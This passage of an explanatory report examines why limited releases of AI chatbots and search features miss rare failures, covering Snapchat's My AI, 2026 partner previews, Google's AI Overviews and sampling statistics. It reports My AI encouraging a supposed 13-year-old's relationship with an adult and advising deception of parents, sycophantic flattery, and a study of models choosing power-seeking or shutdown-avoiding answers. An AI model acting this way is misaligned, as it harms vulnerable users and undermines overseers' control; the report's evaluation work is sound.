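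The correction makes the prediction less precise, because it gives a lot of weight to a small group of conversations. In a pilot of 10,000 conversations, only 500 would involve requests for personal advice, and about ten of those would contain flattery, so a few more or fewer by chance would noticeably change the result. The random error of the corrected estimate is about 2.3 times what the developer would get from 10,000 conversations drawn from the public.

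The invented public share of 30% is also high if "personal advice" means what Anthropic meant by guidance. With Claude's share of 6%, the overall rate after launch would be 0.214%, hardly more than in the pilot. But people asking for personal advice would still get flattery 2% of the time, so a developer learns more from the rate in each group than from the average. OpenAI gave some of this detail when it reported flattery in GPT-5's A/B tests separately for free and paid users.

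Reweighting works only if the model behaves the same way within each group in the pilot as in public, which often looks doubtful. Anthropic's 9% rate for guidance combines a 25% rate for relationships with lower rates for most other subjects. Without the relationship conversations it would be about 7%, so a pilot whose personal questions were all about careers and money would give too low an estimate even after reweighting. Splitting the groups more finely helps, but leaves fewer conversations in each. The public shares can also go out of date, as ChatGPT's June 2024 mix would have for any developer still relying on it a year later.

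The method fails if a group is missing from the pilot altogether, because there is no rate for that group to put into the formula. The developer can only calculate a range for the overall rate. Suppose that teenagers will account for 5% of public use but the pilot had none, and that the predicted rate for everyone else is 0.67%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from about 0.64%, if the model never flatters a teenager, to about 5.64%, if it always does. Applying the adults' rate to teenagers would give a single figure, but only by assuming that the model flatters both groups equally often, which the pilot did not test.

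OpenAI's usage research, including the study by Chatterji and colleagues and a later study of adoption, excluded users who said they were under 18. Outsiders therefore can't use it to learn what share of use comes from minors or how the model behaves with them.

### Snapchat's My AI

In one example of this problem, the messaging app Snapchat launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, in February 2023 for subscribers who paid $3.99 a month. Fortune (2023) reported that Snap already planned to extend it to all 750 million monthly users, and the company did so on April 19, just over seven weeks after the launch. Basheer (2023) puts the number of subscribers at a little over 3 million, so the potential audience grew roughly 250-fold.

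Fortune (2023) describes Snap's chatbot, My AI, at launch as a more restricted version of ChatGPT, designed to follow Snapchat's safety rules. It also had a cartoon avatar and a place at the top of the chat list, above the user's friends. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, noted in a later assessment that My AI calls itself a virtual friend, talks like one, and has a profile that looks like any other user's. Tests of ChatGPT without these features would not have shown how people responded to them.

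During the subscriber stage, about six weeks after launch, Snap reported in *Early learnings from My AI and new safety enhancements* that only 0.01% of responses in the conversations it reviewed contained "non-conforming" language. The term covered sexually explicit words and references to violence, illegal drugs, bullying and hate speech. Most often, the chatbot was repeating inappropriate words from a user's question. Popular topics included films, sports, games, pets and math.

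About two weeks later, Snap announced the release to everyone. Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023) states that 99.5% of responses followed the company's community guidelines. The remaining 0.5% is 50 times the earlier rate. Snap did not explain the difference, and it may have measured a wider range of violations the second time. Subscribers were sending nearly 2 million messages a day. If each message got one reply, the first rate would mean about 200 bad replies a day and the second about 10,000.

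Outsiders meanwhile tested the chatbot by posing as teenagers. In March, while My AI was still open only to subscribers, Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology, signed up as a 13-year-old girl. He told the chatbot he was starting a romantic relationship with someone 18 years older. It answered "That's great news!", according to Dazed. When he said the two planned to have sex, it mentioned safety but also offered suggestions for the occasion. It also explained how to lie to the girl's parents about a trip with the man, according to a post by Raskin's colleague Tristan Harris (@tristanharris, 2023).

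The Irish Times' *A chatbot that can advise teenagers how to hide pot* (2023) recounts that Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post posed as a 15-year-old planning a party and got advice from a chatbot on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. When a mother interviewed by the Florida television station WSVN told the chatbot that she was 13 and asked whether they were allowed to talk, it replied that "Age is just a number".

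Snap's review was poorly suited to finding such replies because it looked for forbidden kinds of language, and a warm message congratulating a child on her new relationship may not contain any. The same message might be harmless if the user were 30, so a reviewer has to know who the user is to judge it. After the launch, Snap added a signal based on users' birthdates so that My AI would take their age into account even if they never mentioned it. That can't be the whole remedy, because the woman in the WSVN interview had typed her supposed age into the chat.

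Neither of Snap's posts gives results by age. The worst conversations with 13-year-olds would barely change an average over millions of messages about films and pets, even if the subscribers included many 13-year-olds. Teenagers are central to Snapchat's audience. More than half of Americans aged 13 to 17 use the app daily, according to After Babel's *What Does a 13-Year-Old See on Snapchat in a Normal Week?*, an article by child-safety campaigners. Snap must have had them in mind when it planned the release to everyone.

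Adults wrote the messages in the outside tests and were looking for trouble, so the tests can't show how often a real 13-year-old received such advice. They do show that the chatbot would give it, and Raskin needed only one account to find out. The evidence was available in the limited release, but finding it took someone posing as the kind of user that Snap's average had hidden.

### The partner previews of 2026

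The developers of some of the most capable models of 2026 considered security when choosing early users. The engineers who tried Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing are probably more technically skilled than almost any other group of testers, and they use it for a narrow purpose.

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was narrower still. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited it to roughly 20 customers approved by the US government. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI said Sol was better at helping people find and repair vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, but it saw some risk of unexpected effects, particularly if people combined the model with other tools. The company called the preview temporary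 and expected to widen access within weeks.

OpenAI had not named any of the customers when the Los Angeles Times covered the release, so outsiders could not judge how closely they resembled ordinary users or reweight their reports to correct for differences. Government vetting can limit who tests a model in other ways. That same month, Anthropic had withdrawn two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. A pilot under such a rule would lose many testers who write in languages other than English.

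Anthropic published evidence about Mythos Preview's character based on ordinary Claude users' conversations, not on the partner program. For a study of personal guidance, the company took conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which older models had been sycophantic. It gave part of each conversation to Mythos Preview and graded what the model wrote next. Mythos Preview was less sycophantic than earlier models, both about relationships and across guidance overall. In one conversation, a person wanted praise for their writing and then an estimate of their intelligence. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview said it did not have enough information to judge.

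Because Anthropic chose hard cases, the test can't show how often Mythos Preview would flatter people in normal use. But it drew on the people the partner program left out. Anthropic could study how the model handled a worried person's questions without a public release, which it had ruled out for Mythos Preview.

### What testers gain by speaking up

Even a well-chosen tester may not report everything. Writers and independent researchers whose work depends on seeing new models early probably worry a lot about losing access. Without lying, they can give readers too favorable a picture by publishing the impressive results first and leaving the odd conversations for later.

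Commercial partners about to build products on a model have a reason to describe its faults bluntly while the developer can still fix them, because those faults would anger their customers and waste their engineers' work. This is a good reason to listen to partners, but a weaker reason to trust their public praise, since a company can send the developer a long list of complaints and still appear in the launch announcement.

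The argument is also stronger for some faults than for others. A partner will complain about a model that invents account balances, but one that agrees too readily with customers may cost the partner nothing and may even bring those customers back. When Snap opened My AI to everyone, it wrote that subscribers "have been loving" the chatbot and cited their nearly 2 million messages a day. Snap had money at stake, but a friendly chatbot that people kept talking to was part of what it was selling.

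Be My Eyes had a different incentive, because confident mistakes made its product worse for the people it serves. Before treating a partner's lack of complaints as good news, a developer should ask whether the fault in question would have harmed that partner.

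## How large must a limited release be to show a rare behavior?

Even testers who matched the public perfectly could miss a rare behavior because they held too few conversations for it to come up. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare harmful answers will occur after launch. Basic probability shows how large a trial must be to contain such an answer, and how much larger it must be for the developer to hear about it.

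### The chance that it happens

Suppose a behavior occurs in a share *p* of conversations, and that one conversation has no effect on the next. The chance that a given conversation is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* conversations are free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model urges a distressed user to cut off their family in 1 of 100,000 conversations, a pilot in which partner companies hold 100,000 conversations will contain one such case on average. But the chance that it contains any is only 63%, because some pilots of that size would have two or three cases and others would have none.

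To find how many conversations give a 95% chance, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The example needs about 300,000 conversations. Google later put the rate of policy violations in AI search answers at one in 7 million, and a behavior that rare would need 21 million conversations.

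By the same rule, if a trial of *n* conversations contains no occurrences of a behavior, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. A fault that never appeared in the first Be My Eyes group's 10,000 sessions could still affect about 1 in 3,300. At the 25,000 daily descriptions the pilot later reached, that would be seven or eight cases a day.

### The chance that somebody reports it

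The rule of three assumes that someone checks every conversation. In most limited releases, the developer relies at least partly on users to notice and report faults. If users report a share *r* of faults, reports arrive at a rate of *p* × *r*, and this product replaces *p* in the formula.

Suppose users report 1 in 50 occurrences of a behavior, a figure invented for illustration. If the behavior occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, there will be about one report for every 5 million conversations.

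| Release | Conversations | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one | Expected reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner pilot | 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Small rollout | 5 million | 50 | Almost 100% | 1 | 63% |
| Full launch | 500 million | 5,000 | Almost 100% | 100 | Almost 100% |

The behavior will probably occur in the partner pilot, but the developer will almost certainly not hear of it. In the small rollout, the model urges about 50 people to cut off their families, and there is still more than a one in three chance that nobody tells the developer. The developer would need 15 million conversations for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. Even then, the report has to reach someone who understands it, and the Indian user's complaint about Sydney did not.

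Selected testers may report problems more diligently than the public. If they reported one occurrence in five, the partner pilot's chance of producing a report would rise from 2% to 18%, which is still low because the pilot has so few conversations.

Reporting rates matter even more for faults that users like. If harmful flattery appeared in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and only 1 in 5,000 users who received it complained, 500 million conversations would produce 5,000 cases and about one complaint.

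The developer could instead read the conversations. A random sample of 10,000 from the rollout's 5 million would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. An automatic grader could search all 5 million for the 50 cases, but if it wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 1,000, staff would have to review about 5,000 false alarms, or 100 for each real case. That would be tedious but feasible, and better than waiting for one report. It works only if the developer has already thought of the behavior and has permission to read the conversations.

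### Many conversations from few people

The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but conversations with the same person usually aren't. Someone who asks about their marriage on Monday may well ask about it again on Thursday, and the model's memory may carry information from the first conversation into the second. Twenty conversations with one person therefore provide less evidence about a model's behavior than one conversation with each of twenty people.

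The design effect measures how much less:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of conversations per person, and *ρ* (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much one person's conversations resemble each other in the behavior under study. It is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations with different people, and 1 if each person either always gets the behavior or never does. Dividing the total number of conversations by *D* gives the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would estimate the rate equally well.

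If 5,000 employees of partner companies hold 20 conversations each and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the pilot's 100,000 conversations provide as much information as about 34,500 independent ones. The first Be My Eyes testers averaged roughly 50 sessions each. With the same *ρ*, their design effect would be 5.9, and 10,000 sessions would provide as much information as about 1,700 independent ones.

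Clustering concentrates the same average number of occurrences in fewer people, which makes it more likely that a pilot has none. In the extreme case where *ρ* is 1, one person in 100,000 gets the behavior every time and nobody else ever does. The chance that a group of 5,000 includes such a person is about 5%, compared with 63% for independent conversations. Real cases will fall in between. Serious character problems may be closer to the extreme case than most, because whether they arise depends heavily on the user's circumstances.

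Developers can estimate *ρ* from their own data, but outsiders who see only a total number of conversations cannot. An announcement that testers held a million conversations is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of testers.

### Telling two versions apart

An A/B test has to do more than catch a behavior once. It has to show whether the new version does it more often than the old one. If the two versions have rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of graded responses needed in each group is about

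*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are the same, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling a 2% rate of sycophancy from a 3% rate takes about 3,800 responses per group, which an automatic grader can easily handle. Telling 0.02% from 0.03% takes about 390,000 per group. In both comparisons the new version's rate is 50% higher than the old one's, but the behavior is a hundred times rarer in the second, so the sample must be about a hundred times larger.

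These figures assume independent responses. If each person contributes 20 and *ρ* is 0.1, the 3,800 becomes about 11,000.

For the behavior that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, detecting that a new version had doubled the rate would take about 2.35 million graded conversations per group, almost eight times the 300,000 needed to see the behavior once. The 5-million-conversation rollout would be just large enough if the developer split it evenly and graded nearly everything. A developer may therefore know that a rare fault exists but be unable to tell whether its latest update made it worse.

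Samples that are too small can also produce differences that don't exist. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared a small open model with the same model after adding random noise to its inputs. Zhou measured each version's tail index, which describes how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer. With 2,000 prompts, the indexes differed by 0.28, well above the 0.10 Zhou set as the smallest difference worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, they differed by only 0.009.

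A standard statistical check found no problem with the pilot, but the estimate used only the most toxic 5% of answers, which left 100 for each version. A tail index is harder to estimate than a simple rate, so a count of flattering replies should be easier to estimate reliably. Still, Zhou recommends calculating the sample size before the test begins, based on the smallest effect worth publishing, and this seems sensible for an A/B test of a model's character too.

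### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer that can't run millions of conversations might try to predict what they would contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) devised a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model can give different answers to the same question, so one harmless answer doesn't show that the question is safe. The method therefore uses the question's "elicitation probability", which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer. If someone asks a question 10,000 times and 30 answers are harmful, its elicitation probability is 0.3%, even if the first answer was harmless.

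The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* for each of *m* test questions.
2. Convert it into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of questions scored at least that high. For the highest score this is about 1/*m*, for the next about 2/*m*, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = *aψ* + *b*, to those ten points.
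5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to predict the highest score among *n* questions after launch, then convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose the fitted line for a test of 1,000 questions runs from a score of −2 at a share of 1 in 100 to −1.5 at 1 in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in questions adds 0.5, so the worst of 100,000 questions after launch should score about −0.5. At these scores, the worst question in the test draws the behavior about 1% of the time, and the worst after launch would draw it about 19% of the time. The straight line has some basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, because the highest values of many distributions follow this pattern.

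The same scores can predict the chance that the behavior appears at least once. That chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which is the formula at the start of this section with a separate probability for each question.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on misuse. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and used small batches to predict the worst query in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the batch sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to launch.

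Another of their experiments came closer to testing the model's character. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, casting it as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, and gave it two-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But when no instructions in the small batch had made the bad answer more likely than the other, the average errors were 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the simpler one. The method's advantage was therefore much smaller in the cases where a developer would most want a forecast.

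Because the line depends on only ten scores, a few unusual questions can tilt it. The experiments also never predicted more than three orders of magnitude ahead, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running billions of queries. For a trusted tester program, the most serious limit is that the method assumes test questions and later questions come from the same mix. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test questions from past use or a small beta test, though replayed conversations also have problems with very rare behaviors.

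In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' chatbot prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it covered a set only about eight times as big as the test set.

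Their explanation is that a small sample may leave out an entire kind of prompt. If the riskiest kind makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts, a test of 250 will probably contain none, so the line will describe only the milder kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its failures follow the line more closely. This reduced the error on these prompts but did not remove it.

Estimating the elicitation probabilities also takes many samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They tested it on sycophancy as well as harmful requests, using two small open models and 20 leading questions, but only on single questions and answers. The method requires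 access to the model's weights, so a developer could use it but a partner company generally could not.

They also found that harmless-looking rewording can change the risk enormously. One request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model had an estimated chance of about 5 in a trillion of producing a harmful answer, and a paraphrase raised that to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer that tests only one wording of a sensitive question therefore learns little about how the model will respond to other wordings. Real users are a good source of wordings that staff would not think of.

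To study a rare behavior, a developer needs examples of it. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million short answers from a small model for each of 20 prompts, so a behavior in 1 of 100,000 answers would appear about 500 times per prompt. They then tested easier ways to produce similar examples. Instructing the model to misbehave took little effort, but the results didn't resemble its natural failures very closely. Training it on genuine examples worked better, but required finding those examples first. No method they tried both took little effort and produced examples that closely resembled natural failures.

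### Behaviors that need time

Every calculation so far assumes that the behavior could have occurred during the trial. If dependence takes eight weeks to develop, its rate in a one-month pilot is zero. The probability of observing it, 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, is then also zero, however many people the developer enrolls.

For dependence that takes eight weeks to develop, the sample size that matters is the number of people who reach the eighth week. A trial with 10,000 people for eight weeks and one with 80,000 people for a single week may produce the same number of conversations, but only the first can show this dependence. However, each person in the longer trial contributes more conversations, which raises the design effect and makes the trial weaker in that respect. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more people, which suits rare faults that appear at once, and more weeks,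 which suits slow ones.

A limited release can also miss faults that occur only in long conversations. In the Bing preview, about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Suppose that a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 chats that long and never in shorter ones. Its overall rate is 1 in 100,000, so an ordinary trial needs 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer recruited people to hold conversations of 50 or more messages, 3,000 conversations would give the same chance. A trial of any size under Microsoft's cap of five turns would miss the fault, because no chat would be long enough.

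A trial also can't include uses that people haven't yet taken up, and ChatGPT's mix of uses changed a good deal within a year. Jones and colleagues note that beta test data can partly correct for differences between test questions and real ones, but not for changes over time. Keeping the first testers on the new version as the release widens would help reveal faults that take weeks to appear, because those testers would have used it for weeks longer than the public, but it would not show what the public will start asking next year.

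## What did a year of Search Labs testing tell Google, and what did it miss?

Google tested AI answers in its search engine for a year and, by the company's count, the trial covered billions of uses. Yet within days of the full US launch in May 2024, people were sharing answers that suggested putting glue on pizza and presented a joke about eating rocks as advice. The trial was large enough to contain such mistakes, and Google had described most of these types of mistake in writing a year earlier. In its published accounts, Google never reported how often they occurred.

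### From volunteers to every American searcher

Google announced the Search Generative Experience (SGE) in May 2023. It placed an AI-written summary above the usual results, with links to supporting pages, and let people ask follow-up questions. People had to opt in through Search Labs, and the feature worked only in English, in the United States and for some types of query (Google, *Supercharging Search with generative AI*). Google began admitting people from a waitlist on May 25 (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023, *3 new ways generative AI can help you search*).

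Google extended the experiment to India and Japan in August, to American teenagers later in the year, and to more than 120 other countries in November. The trade site Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had planned to end the experiment in December 2023 but removed the end date.

On March 22, 2024, Google began showing the summaries, now called AI Overviews, to a small percentage of US searchers who had not signed up. It wanted to learn how "a more general population" would find them, which was sensible because Labs volunteers are not typical searchers. But it limited the test to the kinds of questions it was highly confident of answering well, such as how to get marks off painted walls.

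The US launch followed on May 14. In *Generative AI in Search*, Reid (2024), who ran Google Search, promised access for hundreds of millions of people that week and credited a new Gemini model customised for search. A year earlier, SGE had run on several older models, including PaLM 2 (Venkatachary, 2023, *An overview of SGE*), so part of the year's evidence came from a different system. Reid did not say how many of the billions of uses in Labs involved the new model.

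### What Google measured

Google told The Drum (2023) that Search Labs would let it "talk with people about what they like", and most of the results it published were about whether users liked the product. *Bringing generative AI in Search to more people around the world* (Budaraju, 2023) reported a positive response, with the highest satisfaction among users aged 18 to 24. Google's *Generative AI in Search expands to more than 120 new countries* said the "vast majority of feedback" from the first three countries was positive. Google also checked quality without relying on users' opinions, but it published much less about the results of those checks.

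| Measure | What Google reported | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Higher with overviews | Whether people liked their results | Errors they did not notice |
| Query length | Longer, more conversational questions | That people were searching differently | Whether the answers were right |
| Clicks | More clicks on a link in an overview than on the same page as an ordinary listing | Interest in the cited pages | Whether those pages deserved trust |
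| Side-by-side ratings | That it used them | Which of two results raters preferred | Questions outside the sample, and errors that raters overlooked |
| Red-teaming | Kinds of fault, without rates | Whether a suspected fault could occur | Faults nobody thought to try |
| A share of search traffic | That it ran the test | How overviews handled real searches | Questions outside the chosen categories |

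Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy because people who ask a question usually don't know the answer. Venkatachary reported that Google had found even trained evaluators were more likely to trust fluent, conversational answers and less likely to catch errors in them. Google made SGE less chatty partly for this reason.

The gain in satisfaction is uncertain. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, describes a later randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, in which AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8% and produced no measurable change in satisfaction. This doesn't refute Google's earlier figures, which came from other users and an earlier version, but Google did not publish the size of the gain or explain how it made the comparison. Google's claim about clicks could still be true, since a link inside an overview may do well while the ordinary results below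 it lose far more.

### Google's explanations

In *AI Overviews*, a post published on May 30, 2024, Google gave several reasons for the bad answers. The company had tested the feature on typical queries, on a share of live traffic and with a red team, but wrote that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Some of its reasons excuse the trial much more than others.

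One explanation was that the questions were new. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" That is fair for this particular question, which a trial ten times as large might also have missed. But Google only needed to see similar questions, and people type all sorts of odd ones. Even if just one overview in a million presented a joke as fact, the billions of uses in Labs would have included thousands of such answers. Some of the volunteers who saw them presumably found them funny and didn't report them.

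At least one alarming answer had become public before the launch. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* mentions an overview that had recently advised drinking urine to pass a kidney stone. Google removed the overview within 24 hours. People often search for help with kidney stones, so the novelty of the query doesn't explain the error. Google says it prefers changes that improve many searches to fixing single answers, but whatever it changed in this case did not prevent later failures.

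Google also blamed a "data void", its term for a lack of good material on a topic, since few serious web pages discuss how many rocks to eat. The explanation is accurate, but Google had already used the term in its May 2023 paper and had designed SGE to show no summary in such cases. The rocks answer was therefore a failure of an existing safeguard. Staff could have tested that safeguard without a larger trial or any live users by writing a few thousand absurd questions and counting how many produced an overview.

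The glue answer came from a discussion forum. Cheese sliding off a pizza is an ordinary kitchen problem, so a longer trial would probably have turned up this answer or one like it. The rocks answer came from a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Google pointed out that the overview had "faithfully linked" to this page, but that also means the answer met the company's design goal of showing only what web pages support. An evaluator who checked only for support would have passed it, so catching the fault required asking whether the page was serious.

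Google wrote that overviews had misread a page in a small number of cases, a fault that was also on the 2023 list of known faults. A larger trial would have contained more of these errors but might not have exposed them, because they look plausible and few people check the source. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives a later example in which Google found a website listing the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, then claimed there was no record of his induction. Testing on questions with known answers is a far more efficient way to find such errors than waiting for complaints.

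Google's best excuse is that some searches seemed designed to produce errors. The launch did change what people typed, because once bad answers became a public joke, people had a reason to look for new ones and to try the famous ones themselves. A quiet trial gives users little reason to do this, however long it runs. But publicity seems to matter more than a full launch, since Bing's preview drew people trying to provoke it in its first week, while it still had a waitlist. Google could have produced some of the same searches by rewarding Labs users for finding the worst answers.

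A bad answer matters even if someone provoked it deliberately, because a small child might sincerely ask about eating rocks. The same applies to the answers outside testers got from Snapchat's My AI.

Finally, some of the screenshots were fakes. Google wrote that overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared", and it encouraged people to check by running the searches themselves. No trial could have found these overviews, because the system never produced them. But outsiders can't reliably expose a fake by repeating the search, because identical searches can produce different overviews seconds apart, and Google was changing the system as the screenshots spread. They have to rely on Google, which can check its own records of what it displayed.

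### The fixes and the one-in-7-million figure

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire, and restricted user-written material that might give misleading advice. It also stopped showing overviews for some queries where they hadn't helped and tightened the conditions for health questions. Most of these changes control when an overview appears or what it may draw on. They can reduce harm quickly, but they don't show that the model got better at recognising jokes.

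In the same post, Google said it found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. A violation means the overview contained something potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules. Giving the wrong year for a museum's opening would not count, so the figure provides almost no evidence about accuracy. Google said only that, in its tests, overviews were "on par" in accuracy with featured snippets, the passages it quotes from single web pages, and it gave no rate for either.

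The figure also counts unique queries, so it doesn't measure the share of searches that went wrong or the share of people who saw a harmful answer. If 10,000 people type the same question and receive the same dangerous advice, that presumably counts as one violation. The figure includes only the violations that Google found. The post mentions user feedback and outside reports but doesn't explain whether staff searched for other cases.

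In June 2024, Reid told employees not to hold back features over "occasional problems". According to EMEA Tribune's *Google search head says company has to take risks with AI*, a reprint of a CNBC story, she called for extensive testing but added that "we won't always find everything and that just means that we respond". This policy is reasonable for errors that readers recognise as absurd, such as advice to put glue on pizza, but it works less well for a plausible mistake about a medicine, which may go unreported.

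Google brought overviews to six more countries in August. Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* reported that people who used them searched more and were more satisfied, much the same claim the company had made on launch day and in its account of the failures. Without the underlying numbers, outsiders can't tell whether satisfaction dipped in between, but if it did, Google evidently did not treat the dip as a warning.

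### Error rates from outside Google

By May 2025 AI Overviews had reached 200 countries, and outside researchers have since published some of the error rates that Google left out. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes tests that the AI company Oumi ran for The New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions with known answers. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, Gemini 3.

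Support from the cited pages was much weaker. Of the 1,609 newer overviews Oumi could fully assess, only 39% were correct and had every claim supported by the pages they cited. On 158 questions that allowed a direct comparison, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94% with the new model, but the share that was both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version of the set are within about 3% of their scores on the original. The objection about searches has some merit, because OpenAI built the set from questions that at least one AI model had failed. Oumi, which makes software for checking AI claims, also had a commercial interest in the subject.

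Headlines can exaggerate how many wrong answers a 9% error rate produces. Search Engine Land applied that rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and got tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, assuming that every search shows an AI Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found one on 13.7% of 55,393 trending US queries in March and April 2026, which would reduce the total to about 7 million an hour. This estimate is still rough, because neither the questions used to measure the error rate nor the trending queries were typical. But a 9% error rate would mean 630,000 wrong answers in every 7 million overviews, while Google reported fewer than one violation in that number.

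Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% lacked support. Most of these claims were missing from the pages, but a page contradicted 2.7% of all claims.

Health questions produced worse results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated in *Does the Citation Matter?* that the cited pages supported about 57% of the cited statements, with a margin of error of more than ten points either way. Their questions were longer than most searches, and the two studies used different software to judge support, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much worse overviews are on health.

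Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against lists that physicians had written for each question. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews contained that claim. Among overviews that had passed a general check for factual errors, 28% still contained such a claim. Evaluators who know which mistake to look for will find problems that they would miss if asked only about accuracy in general. The overviews did much better on emergencies, with 94.9% referring people to care with suitable urgency.

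Support and accuracy were unrelated in this study, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. This fits the rocks case, in which the answer had a source and was still ridiculous. Google's main safeguard, the supporting web page, therefore seems less protective than the company suggested.

The 2023 safeguards also included a disclaimer on health answers, where appropriate, telling people to consult a professional. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) checked 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care and found medical safeguards in 11% of the overviews. Not every question needs a warning, but 11% seems low for this subject.

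Evidence on source quality is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that overviews cited more credible websites than the ordinary results on the same page. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews on health topics cited slightly less credible websites, with more commercial publishers and fewer hospitals and public agencies. In Oumi's test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources, nearly two years after Google restricted user-written material.

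None of these studies covers May 2024, so they can't show how accurate overviews were at launch. They do show that outsiders could use a few thousand questions to measure errors that Google's published results from a year of live testing did not measure.

### Judgment about sources, and character

The failures of May 2024 came more from poor judgment about sources than from personality. The glue answer repeated a bad source, but it did not flatter anyone or encourage anyone to depend on it. Google had deliberately given SGE very little personality, training it to avoid the first person, keep a neutral tone and not present a persona.

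During the Labs trial, SGE could seem to agree with a false or offensive premise in a question, even when the pages it cited were reliable. Google's *How we’re responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search* acknowledged this in 2023 and announced an update to train the model to recognise such questions. This fault was closer to a character trait than the others and resembles sycophancy, since people who hold a false belief tend to build it into their questions and may be pleased to see it confirmed. Google found it while users were reporting high satisfaction.

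The rocks answer would have passed a check for whether a source supported it, much as flattery passes a satisfaction metric in character testing. Publicity also complicates the evidence about a chatbot's character, as it did with Bing, because the developer has to work out which strange replies users provoked.

### AI Mode's path to launch

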